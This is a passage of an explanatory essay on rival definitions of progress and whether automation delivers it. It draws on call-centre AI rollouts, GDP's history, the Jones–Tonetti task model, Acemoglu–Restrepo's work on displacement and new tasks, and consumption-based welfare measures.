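# Does progress mean automation? Rival definitions of progress and who should choose among them

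## What progress, automation and tasks mean in this dispute

Progress is change for the better, judged by some stated standard. Philosophers, economists and politicians have argued over that standard since the eighteenth century. The argument has become practical again because software can now do much work that only people could do a few years ago. Many disagreements about whether a machine should take over a piece of work are really disagreements about what would count as an improvement.

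On 24 September 2026, Virgin Media O2, a British broadband and mobile operator, announced that an AI voice agent now talks to customers who ring about certain routine broadband faults and tries to diagnose the problem, according to Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls*. Anyone who needs more help can still reach a person. Alan Stott, the chief operating officer, described the change as "supporting our people, not replacing them". These calls are a small share of the company's call volume, and management plans to judge the service by monitoring calls and collecting customer feedback, according to EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls*.

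A customer whose router works again after four minutes would probably call AI in call centres progress, as would a finance director if each call now costs less. An adviser might not, if the easy calls have gone and only the difficult ones remain. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) describes this in South Africa's outsourcing industry, where AI takes the routine work and leaves people with harder problems that take longer. Some customers also cope badly without a human voice, and critics of job cuts at the energy supplier British Gas fear that vulnerable customers will lose out, according to IBTimes UK's *British Gas Owner's AI Drive Leaves 1,300 Call Centre Workers Without Jobs* (2026).

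More facts about the software would not settle the matter. Two people could agree on the cost per call, the time to a fix and the number of advisers who left, and still disagree about whether things had got better. The company's own test, customer feedback, already involves a choice of standard. It measures how the service goes for customers, and an adviser's day could become much worse without changing the feedback.

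### Tasks, automation and augmentation

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as washing a load of shirts. A job is a bundle of tasks. MIT's *Definitions for Key Terms Used in Power and Progress*, a glossary for a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, gives the example of a supermarket worker who stocks shelves, tracks inventory, schedules shifts and answers customers' questions. Machines usually take over only some of those tasks.

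Automation happens when a machine takes over a task that people did, as the washing machine took over scrubbing. Augmentation happens when a machine helps a person do a task without taking it over. A steam iron makes ironing quicker, but somebody still has to iron. New tasks are work for people that did not exist before a technology created the need for it, such as repairing washing machines.

A call centre can combine automation, augmentation and new tasks. The voice agent automates some fault calls. On other calls, a tool named Lumi AI augments the human adviser by listening to the conversation and giving prompts, which Virgin Media O2 says draw on millions of earlier conversations. The new tasks are not always attractive. EconoTimes reported that some workers interviewed by CNBC had more time for customers, while others had extra work correcting notes that AI had written.

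Whether a tool automates work or augments it depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. Lumi can suggest a specific fix, and finding the fix used to be part of the adviser's work. If diagnosis counts as a separate task, Lumi automates it and augments the conversation around it. Stott's assurance is similarly loose. Software can replace people at a task without replacing anyone in a job, but it can also go on to replace them in the job later.

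Terms are used just as loosely in the dispute over job cuts at British Gas. In July 2026 its owner, Centrica, announced plans to cut about 1,300 jobs over two years, which would shrink its customer operations workforce by roughly 14 percent, according to STV News' *British Gas owner Centrica plans overhaul with 1,300 job cuts*. CXM's *British Gas Cuts 1,300 Contact Centre Jobs* reports both sides of the dispute. The GMB trade union argues that the jobs are going to chatbots. Centrica's chief executive, Chris O'Shea, denies that AI is driving the cuts and points to changing customer behaviour, since over 90 percent of customers now try digital channels first. The disagreement is partly about fact, but it also depends on what counts as automation. When a customer uses a website to do something that an adviser once did over the phone, a machine has taken over the adviser's task, with some unpaid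 help from the customer. That is automation whether or not anyone calls the website AI, so the union could be right that machines are replacing workers even if O'Shea is right that AI isn't driving the cuts.

### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up either the incomes that production generates or the spending on it. Prime Economics' *Origins of National Income* gives the spending formula as consumption plus private investment plus public spending plus exports minus imports plus the change in inventories.

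Productivity is output divided by what went into producing it, most often hours of work. Economists use growth accounting to estimate total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

Productivity can rise while output stays the same. Suppose 50 advisers settle 1,000 calls a day, and a year later 25 advisers and a voice agent settle the same 1,000. Calls per adviser have doubled, but the number of settled calls has not changed. Whether national output rises depends on what the other 25 people do next and on what the company does with the money it saves. Sometimes automation does not even raise productivity. The MIT glossary calls this "so-so automation" and gives as examples self-checkout tills, which shift the scanning from a paid cashier to an unpaid shopper, and customer support so rigid that it drives customers away.

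Some benefits are also left out of GDP entirely. Virgin Media O2 claims to have saved its callers more than 400,000 hours in one year by adding AI to its phone system and training 5,000 support agents across more subjects. It says these changes together cut call transfers by 1.3 million. That works out at almost nineteen minutes for each avoided transfer, so the total probably includes other savings. Even a tenth of it would be a real gain for callers, but GDP does not include those hours because nobody sells them.

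### Three questions that people run together

This dispute involves three questions. What counts as progress is a question about values, which evidence alone cannot answer. Once somebody has set a standard, whether automation brings progress is a question of cause and effect, and the answer may differ from one call centre to the next. Who may decide is a question about authority. A person can be sure that the voice agent is an improvement and still think the decision belongs to the advisers, the customers or a regulator.

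O'Shea and the GMB are arguing about what caused the job cuts. Even if they agreed on the cause, they would still have to ask whether a British Gas with fewer advisers is better, and for whom.

Some positions draw much of their force from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. The MIT glossary defines the "productivity bandwagon" as the idea that technological progress automatically raises productivity and that everyone then benefits. Anyone who believes this has no need to check whether a particular automation helps. The glossary's "techno-optimist" thinks that the path of technology is fixed and that delay is waste, which leaves nothing to decide. These are critics' descriptions, and a careful optimist would qualify the claims more. Acemoglu and Johnson define progress as shared prosperity, meaning that all members of society must benefit from the gains. They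 specify who must gain but say much less about what counts as a gain, so their definition could be combined with almost any of its rivals.

### How science, betterment and GDP came together

Two thinkers of the French Enlightenment, Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot (1727–1781) and the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), did much to link scientific advances to improvements in human life. They argued that free institutions let talented people flourish and advance knowledge, which in turn advances political freedom. Both allowed for setbacks, and even thought that war and conquest could help in the long run by uniting scattered groups. Neither rigorously defined human well-being, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*. Condorcet, who wrote his history of the human mind during the Terror, still held that nature had joined truth, happiness and virtue by a chain "which cannot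 be broken".

Jean-Jacques Rousseau had already denied the connection in 1750, writing that the sciences and arts had added nothing to true happiness. This remained a minority view for a long time. Hegel and Marx went further than Condorcet and treated progress as a law of history, while Kant, on one contested reading, thought it only possible, and only under good institutions. In the twentieth century, after the world wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage, even the belief that progress was possible came to look naive. Philosophers have recently returned to the idea, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the emerging view as far more modest, with progress "merely possible, open-ended, local, and non-linear".

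During the same decades, economists were developing the statistic that would come to stand in for progress. It grew out of a dispute over the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In 1915 the American socialist Scott Nearing calculated that this share was only about half. Nahum Stone, another socialist, approved of Nearing's politics but thought his calculation was wrong and put the share nearer 70 percent. Stone's honesty so impressed Malcolm Rorty, a conservative business economist, that Rorty invited him to lunch, and the two proposed what became the National Bureau of Economic Research. Rockoff (2020) tells this story in *Off to a Good Start* and notes that the bureau began as the "Committee on the Distribution of Income".

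The Great Depression changed what people wanted from the figures. In June 1932 the US Senate passed a resolution from Robert La Follette calling for official estimates of national income. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), La Follette believed that federal spending could end the slump and needed to know where to direct it. The Commerce Department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau, and its report, *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), credits him with being "in full charge of the work".

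Kuznets used the opening pages to warn readers against misreading the estimates. The estimates left out illegal trades such as bootlegging, as well as unpaid work within families, which he regarded as part of family life rather than of the nation's business life. He wrote that a single figure suggests more precision than the thing it measures has, and that the danger is worse with national income because opposing social groups fight over it. Prime Economics quotes him rejecting the inferences that a 30 percent fall in national income means a 30 percent fall in welfare, and that a country with double the income of another is twice "as well off". In the best-known sentence, which also appears in the chapter *Measuring the economy*, he wrote that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income".

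Kuznets, Epstein and Jenks (1941), in *Concept of National Income*, called national income "an appraisal notion" and defined it as the net value of all economic goods that the nation produces, adding that every term in the definition rests on common agreement. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as an economic good. For example, the sale of a washing machine adds to GDP, but GDP doesn't fall when the machine replaces hours of scrubbing at home, because that unpaid work was never counted.

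GDP caught on largely because it was useful. John Maynard Keynes used Kuznets's statistics to estimate the American multiplier, the amount by which national income rises for each extra dollar of investment or public spending, at about 2.5. With that estimate, a government that had lost £100 billion of GDP could calculate that it needed about £40 billion of new spending to recover it. A finance minister could not have worked that out from a measure of happiness. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Measures of national income and output*, wartime planning created more demand for the figures, and the United Nations later set international rules for compiling them. Kuznets preferred other totals, above all net national product, which subtracts the wear on machines and buildings. GDP nevertheless became "the statistic of choice for policymakers and journalists", in Rockoff's words. The United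 Nations now has a programme of work called Beyond GDP.

So a tool for managing slumps became a general score. GDP does its original job well, and Kuznets's warning concerns the other one.

### Technical power and outcomes

Jason Crawford, an American writer on the history and philosophy of progress, distinguishes two kinds of progress. Progress in technical power means better science, machines and organisation and more production, which increase a society's ability to do whatever it decides to do. Crawford calls this "progress in capabilities", a label that is easily confused with the economist Amartya Sen's quite different use of "capabilities". Progress in outcomes means movement toward what is ultimately good. Crawford defines good outcomes in terms of human well-being, which for him includes knowledge, beauty, love and purpose as well as health and happiness.

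Crawford thinks that gains in power generally lead to better outcomes, and that over the long run the two depend on each other. But he rejects Condorcet's unbreakable chain. He argues that power has to be steered, and that technology in an evil social system can do more harm than good. He finds the question "progress towards what?" interesting, but thinks it is urgent only if the strands of progress are diverging.

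The slogan "progress is automation" leaves out the steps between technical power and a better outcome, any of which can fail. Automation adds to technical power almost by definition, since a machine can now do something that previously took a person. For the outcome to improve, the machine also has to do the task well enough, or cheaply enough, to raise productivity. Somebody has to receive the gain, through lower prices, higher pay, shorter hours or dividends. Those people then have to be better off in the sense that matters, and by enough to outweigh what the displaced advisers lose. Someone who defines progress as output can stop early in this sequence, which may be why the slogan sounds nearly self-evident to some people and plainly false to others.

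The four definitions of progress in this dispute all judge it in terms of human lives. The biologist David Graber, by contrast, valued wild nature above human happiness, and by that standard almost everything people do is the reverse of progress. On the output definition, a society advances when it produces goods and services of greater market value. On the consumption definition, it advances when people get more to use and enjoy, including more consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its buyers above what they pay for it. On the subjective wellbeing definition, it advances when people rate their own lives more highly or feel better, which researchers usually measure by asking for answers on a scale from 0 to 10. On the capability definition, which comes from Sen, it advances when people can actually choose among a wider set of lives, each made up of "functionings" such as being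 healthy or taking part in public affairs.

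## Progress as output

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, enough to multiply it nearly twentyfold over 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period without changing the growth rate. It may have taken all those inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's argument.

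People who equate progress with output usually see market value as a means to other things. They argue that food, heating, hospitals, schools and free evenings all use up resources, so a society that produces more per person can have more of them. They also claim that output rose mostly because machines took over people's tasks. Farming employed about 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000, according to Quartz (2026), and the country did not go hungry. If both claims are right, progress is mostly automation.

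People who define progress differently mostly dispute the first claim. Economists can check the second against data, but they need some account of how tasks combine to produce output.

### How tasks combine into output

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and a firm picks whichever costs less. Suppose a telephone adviser costs £20 an hour and settles ten calls in that time, so that each call costs £2. The firm keeps the adviser while software costs more than £2 a call, and switches once it costs less. In symbols, the amount done of task $i$ is

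$$Y_i=\psi_{ki}K_i+\psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

where $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the capital and labour that the firm assigns to the task, and each $\psi$ is the amount of the task that one unit of capital or labour gets done. Better software raises $\psi_k$ on the tasks that software does.

Within a task, then, machines and people are perfect substitutes. Across tasks they are not, since a broadband company with superb software for answering the phone still needs somebody to mend the cable. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For two groups of tasks, with weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for their importance, output is

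$$Y=\left(\alpha_1Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\alpha_2Y_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the inner exponents are negative. As the economy produces more of group 2, that group's term shrinks toward zero, so group 1 sets a ceiling on output. Tasks that limit output in this way are called weak links. The idea draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

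The algebra is simplest when $\sigma$ is 1/2, because the formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{Y}=\frac{\alpha_1}{Y_1}+\frac{\alpha_2}{Y_2}$$

This works like a journey in two stages. If one stage becomes instantaneous, the traveller saves the time that stage used to take and no more. Now let the tasks in group 2 become free and unlimited, so that their term disappears. In competitive markets, the term's share of the old total equals the group's share of GDP, which we can call $s$. What remains is $1-s$ of the old total, so

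$$\frac{Y_{new}}{Y_{old}}=\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. For any elasticity $\sigma$ below 1, the factor is $\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, where $s$ is the share of GDP that becomes free and unlimited. Jones and Tonetti also apply this formula to all the work people could do remotely at a computer, which they take to earn half of labour income, or a third of GDP.

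| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output from free software (2% of GDP) | Gain from free cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

In the journal article that Conversable Economist summarises, Jones calculates that replacing half of all inputs would raise output by 19 percent. That figure depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which he sets at 0.2 and which nobody observes directly.

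The calculation also somewhat understates the gain, because it holds the amount of every other task fixed, which in effect leaves the programmers idle once software is free. If all the resources that now go into software moved to other tasks, then with an elasticity of 1/2 the gain would be closer to 4 percent than 2. That is still far less than most people would guess "infinite software" is worth.

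Economists who estimate how easily capital replaces labour nearly always find an elasticity below 1, and a 2022 review of those estimates put the average at about 0.3. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still than the one between capital and labour, and they use 0.3. They also cite evidence from computers. A chip now holds 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3 percent. If computers could easily have replaced everything else, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them as computing got cheaper.

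### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti apply this model to American private business from 1950 to 2023, with separate estimates for farming and four industries. Official statistics supply output, capital, labour, and capital's and labour's shares of income. No agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. They call this a "heroic measurement", which is a fair description. By these estimates, machines did about a third of business tasks in 1950 and about four fifths by 2023. In a typical year, machines took on 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

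They also have to assume that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks left behind. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for them. People are slow at the tasks they find hard, so those tasks use a lot of labour.

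Growth in total factor productivity then splits into two parts:

productivity growth = improvement common to all tasks + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

To estimate the common improvement, Jones and Tonetti start from the growth in labour's effective productivity, which was 2.3 percent a year. Some of that growth came from automation, which crowded the same workers onto fewer tasks, so that each remaining task got more labour. At the measured rate of automation, crowding accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points. That leaves roughly −0.1 for everything else, meaning that people barely improved at the tasks they kept. This seems plausible because the official data already exclude the effect of more schooling, and a graduate today with no computer probably inverts a matrix about as well as a graduate did in 1950.

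Productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, and capital received about 35 percent of income. For the calculation to hold, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

Automating a task saves no money at first, because a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as a worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth came from new companies. The answer is hardly any if Google counts as new only in its first year, and nearly all if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

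Their preferred test is therefore to freeze the set of automated tasks in 1950 and let everything else, including the machines already in use, improve as it actually did. Private business then loses at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Farming loses 28 percent with the same freeze. Freezing automation in 1987 removes 20 percent of later productivity growth in computer manufacturing, about half in retail and software, and 57 percent in motor vehicles.

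These figures have changed over time. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more, and the freeze eliminated essentially all productivity growth. In February, their answer was "around half" of past economic growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of their talk. The March draft, the source of the 87 percent, still includes a warning that its numbers may change. Half and 87 percent measure slightly different things, since output also grows when the economy adds capital and hours, but the range is still wide.

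The finding depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that estimate, the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the finding almost disappears. Using an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3 matters less, and leaves the lost growth at 57 percent or more. The claim that automation drove most productivity growth is therefore plausible, but I would not give a precise figure for its share.

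### Weak links and the future

In his May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) used the same model to simulate future growth in two scenarios. If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person is only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 15 percent above it by 2060. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 and income is about three times its old trend.

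The long-run outcome depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a percent a year, and nearly all income goes to workers. At the historical pace, nobody could use growth figures to tell these futures apart for about 75 years.

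Many people who follow AI closely think this is much too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the model but disputes the dates. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include calming a dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. The blogger expects machines to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth requires, because robots will soon learn physical work in the general way that AI has learned office work. Human work would then no longer hold back growth. Other limits, such as energy, would remain, but the blogger still expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

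A different objection is that the model leaves out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real firms would aim their research at whichever bottleneck was costing them most. The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI, or a stock of digital workers that grows with investment. Coey concedes that listing such extensions is much easier than building them.

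Both objections have merit, because the historical record comes from machines that each did a narrow range of things. For instance, NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* reports that patents related to interpersonal tasks rose from almost none to only about 5 percent of the total by 2010. A system that could learn any task would break that pattern. Jones answers that the change takes longer than people expect even when the technology works. He cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading twenty years after they first finished a desert race.

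Economists mostly side with Jones. Asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, economists and AI experts forecast annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, against 2.4 percent in 2025, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, which is a disagreement about weak links, and much less about how fast it will arrive.

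Little of this weakens the case for automation. Jones, Tonetti and their critics all think that growth comes from moving tasks to machines that improve faster than people, but they disagree about how soon the remaining tasks will be automated.

### The argument for automating everything

Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI systems, announced at its launch that it wants to enable "the full automation of the economy" (quoted by Zvi in *You Better Mechanize*). Its founders think full automation is inevitable, but they also argue separately that it is desirable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write in *The future of AI is already written* that the benefits of automating every job will probably far exceed the costs, so people should speed it up. They expect vast material abundance, medical cures that lengthen billions of lives, and unprecedented invention.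 They also hope for an end to chronic pain and a greater capacity for joy.

Weak links support this argument better than the reasons originally given for it. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, making 95 percent of tasks free would raise output about 3.6 times, and output would stay at that level until people got better at the other 5 percent. Making every task free would remove that limit. Someone who judges progress by output alone therefore has most to gain from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the ones people are most reluctant to hand over.

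The founders, though, say little about costs beyond acknowledging the understandable wish to keep human labour relevant. In a companion essay, *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages may fall below subsistence, and rely on other sources of income to make most people better off anyway. But GDP would rise regardless of who received that income.

In his working paper of the same name as the talk, Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, since breaking a single link can bring down the whole chain. An AI system that is very good at software could help somebody hack the financial system long before other systems cure cancer. Jones also estimates how much it would be worth spending to reduce the danger. American regulators and economists commonly value a statistical life at around 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 percent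 risk of death is worth about 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year on safety, if the spending worked. These arguments weaken the case for hurrying, though they don't show that full automation would be bad.

The benefits that Mechanize's founders emphasize most, such as longer lives and less pain, are reasons for wanting output rather than output itself. A reader could accept them all and still define progress by health or happiness, with automation as the means.

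### Growth that did not come from automation

The claim that progress is automation is too strong even for somebody who cares only about output. By Jones and Tonetti's own figures, sources other than machines outpacing people contributed up to 1.5 of the 3.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth in farming, and up to 9 of the 12.8 points in computer manufacturing. Better seeds might explain some of the farming figure, since they raise the harvest without taking over anybody's task. The calculation leaves out growth in schooling, because the official productivity data count it as better labour.

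In the model, machines improve because research produces new ideas, and better machines then do more of the work, including some of the research. In the baseline version of the historical simulation, long-run growth would eventually fade away if the population stopped growing. Automation is how the ideas reach production, so it would be strange to credit growth to automation alone.

Jones and Tonetti's model also omits new tasks, which matters more here. Their list contains only tasks that people did in 1950 and that people or machines still do today. They acknowledge that "repair the computer" and "enter data into a spreadsheet" did not always exist, and explain that a fixed list keeps the model simple. But a fixed list cannot show how much growth came from new work. Adding a task to their model could even lower output, because each extra task is another potential weak link, whereas in real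 life people take on a task like computer repair because the computer is worth having.

### Displacement, reinstatement and new work

Daron Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo added new tasks to the analysis, most accessibly in a 2019 article, *Automation and New Tasks*. They separate three effects of a technology on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the direct loss, as when the voice agent takes the adviser's routine calls. The productivity effect raises demand, because cheaper production makes firms and customers richer and they spend some of the money on things that people still make. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have the advantage.

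Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement and reinstatement almost cancelled out in the United States between 1947 and 1987, each at roughly half a percent of labour demand a year. In the three decades after 1987, displacement rose to about 0.7 percent a year and reinstatement fell to about 0.35 percent, and productivity growth was too slow to make up the difference. The estimates are indirect, since they infer both effects from changes in the labour share within industries, but the contrast between the two periods is large.

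In these terms, so-so automation is displacement with little productivity effect. The adviser in the earlier example costs £2 a call. Software that settles a call for £1.98 displaces the adviser completely but saves only 2p, which leaves almost nothing with which to create other work. Software that does it for 10p displaces the adviser just as completely but frees £1.90 a call for lower prices, higher pay or something new.

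In the smooth version of Jones and Tonetti's model, every automated task is so-so on the day it switches, because the machine and the worker then cost the same. Any later gain depends on whether the machine improves. A self-checkout till that is no better after ten years never makes up for the lost cashier's job, while a voice agent that halves in cost every year soon makes up for the job it replaced, at least in output. A technology's price on the day a firm adopts it is therefore a poor basis for either side to judge it.

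Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, reaches the related conclusion that automation can be good for workers, but only if machines vastly outperform them. Charles Jones gives radiologists as a hopeful example. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton wanted medical schools to stop training them, but there are more radiologists now, on higher pay, because reading scans is only part of their job. Uber drivers are the unhappy example, since a self-driving car could take over all their tasks at once.

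The best evidence on new tasks comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. The paper compares successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles to find titles that had not appeared before, such as "wind turbine technician". About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. The paper also matches patents to occupations. Inventions that augmented an occupation's work tended to bring new titles, but those that automated its tasks did not.

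Some new job titles surely rename old work or divide it more finely. But even if the true figure were half as high, it would be hard to describe the last eighty years as machines taking tasks from a fixed list, because people found many new tasks while machines took over many old ones. This is why some economists want to steer research towards technologies that create work for people.

New work does not necessarily suit the people who lost the old work. Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, shows that the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who work or look for work has declined since the 1970s and 1980s, and that it has fallen more among men without degrees. Restrepo thinks it unlikely that these men simply earned enough to choose leisure, as Keynes once predicted people would. GDP per person can keep growing during such a decline.

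### What GDP leaves out

GDP omits unpaid work, including work that automation shifts to consumers. When a supermarket installs self-checkout tills, shoppers do the scanning unpaid. The supermarket's wage bill falls and its sales stay the same, so its measured productivity rises. Part of that gain is work that has moved from paid staff to shoppers.

Free services cause the opposite error. A household that once bought a printed encyclopaedia and now reads a free one online spends less, so GDP can fall even as the household learns more. A cheap cure for a disease that used to need years of expensive treatment could also lower GDP while making people healthier. Conversable Economist suggests that the gains from AI research in health and clean energy may matter more for human well-being than its effect on growth. If so, GDP will miss much of the technology's value.

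The third omission is damage. A factory's output counts in full even if the factory poisons a river, and if the government pays a contractor to clean the river, that work counts too.

Defenders of GDP reasonably reply that it was never meant to include these things. To add a parent's childcare or a clean river, statisticians would have to make up a price, and two honest statisticians could make up very different ones. They already do this in a few cases, for example by estimating the rent homeowners would pay if they were tenants. But each such estimate makes GDP less useful for forecasting tax revenue or managing a slump.

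The reply is awkward for anyone who defines progress by GDP, because a rise in GDP cannot by itself show that the self-checkout till or the factory was an improvement. An advocate of output can still argue that richer countries usually end up with healthier people and cleaner rivers. That is often true, but it means judging progress by health and clean rivers rather than by output.

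## Progress as consumption

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production". He was attacking laws that protected manufacturers at their customers' expense, but the point applies to machines too. A town could create jobs by banning washing machines and paying people to wash sheets by hand. Few residents would call this progress, because they would pay more for the same clean sheets.

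Economists who judge progress by consumption usually count free services, time off and extra years of life as well as the things people buy. In their view, a firm is right to automate a task if people end up with more of all this. They value a job for the wage it pays and the goods it produces, so they think people would lose nothing if they could get both without the job.

### A random life in France or America

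Before his work on weak links, Charles Jones tried to build a single measure of this broader kind of consumption with fellow economist Peter Klenow. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) imagine a person named Rawls, after the philosopher John Rawls, who must live his whole life in one country without knowing whose life he will get. He could be rich or poor, work long hours or none, or die young. They ask what share of American consumption would make him indifferent between a random life in the United States and a random life in France.

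That share is France's "consumption-equivalent welfare". Jones and Klenow take the veil of ignorance from the philosopher but reject his focus on the worst-off, and give everybody's life equal weight. In the simplest version of their formula, the share $\lambda$ for France ($F$) relative to the United States ($U$) is

$$\log\lambda=\frac{e_F-e_U}{e_U}\,u_F+(\log c_F-\log c_U)+\big(v(\ell_F)-v(\ell_U)\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_F^2-\sigma_U^2)$$

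The first term is life expectancy, $e$. The French live about 3.5 percent longer than Americans. The value of a year of French life, $u_F$, is about 4.3 under the paper's assumptions, so a life 1 percent longer is worth about as much as 4.3 percent more consumption every year. Jones and Klenow get this value by assuming that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth 6 million dollars, in line with studies of how much people will pay to avoid a risk of death.

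The second term compares average consumption, $c$. Because it uses logarithms, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and an extra 1,000 dollars raises welfare more for a poor household than for a rich one.

In the third term, $\ell$ is the share of waking hours people spend away from work, and $v$ is the value they get from it. The last term accounts for inequality, where $\sigma$ measures how widely consumption varies between people. Rawls dislikes variation because he might be one of the poor. At the American level of inequality, he would give up about 13 percent of average consumption to live in a country where everybody consumed the same amount.

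Jones and Klenow's full calculation uses household surveys and adds a term for inequality in working hours. In 2005, France's income per person was 67 percent of the American figure.

| | United States | France | Effect on French welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income consumed | 90% | 79% | −14% |
| Life expectancy in years | 77.4 | 80.1 | +17% |
| Hours worked per person per year | 877 | 535 | +9% |
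| Variation in consumption ($\sigma$) | 0.54 | 0.42 | +11% |
| Variation in yearly hours worked (standard deviation) | 1,091 | 747 | +13% |

Together, these changes raise France's figure from 67 percent to 92 percent of the American level. Longer lives, shorter hours and greater equality make up for most of the gap in output.

Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, income and welfare have a correlation of 0.98, which supports using GDP to distinguish countries as different as Malawi and Italy. But the two measures typically differ by about 35 percent, so income is a much poorer guide to closer comparisons, the kind that decisions about automation usually involve.

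The formula also counts working hours only as a loss, which grows with the square of the hours. With the paper's settings, ending all work in America while everybody's consumption stayed the same would be worth as much as a rise in consumption of between 40 and 50 percent. A call-centre adviser who lost a job and received the same income from the state would count as better off. The measure also treats unpaid work at home as leisure, so the time shoppers spend scanning their own groceries would not count as work.

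Jones and Klenow (2016) leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, and they judge every country by a single set of preferences. In the online appendix, they add that their index handles transitions badly, because it uses one year's data and assumes that hours worked and death rates at each age will stay the same. This is a serious limitation for judging automation, since much of the harm to displaced workers happens during the transition.

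### What a free service is worth

Household surveys record what people spend, so a free map or encyclopaedia still counts for almost nothing in Jones and Klenow's measure. Economists led by Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford try to measure the benefits of free goods directly through consumer surplus. If a customer would pay up to 30 dollars for something that costs 10, the surplus is 20. For a free service, the surplus is the full amount the service is worth to its user.

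Prices don't show that value, so the economists offer people money to give up the service. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) asked a representative sample of American internet users to choose between keeping Facebook for a month and giving it up for a sum of money. They varied the sum and gave the choices real consequences. The median user wanted about 42 dollars to give it up for a month. The "B" stands for benefits, and the method adds these values to the growth of ordinary GDP.

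The simplest version multiplies the yearly value, 506 dollars, by 202 million American users. That adds 102 billion dollars to national income in 2017 and raises annual growth since 2003 by 0.05 percentage points. A second version also estimates the price at which nobody would have used Facebook, and raises annual growth by 0.11 points. Ordinary growth over the period averaged 1.83 percent a year, so either figure is large for one website.

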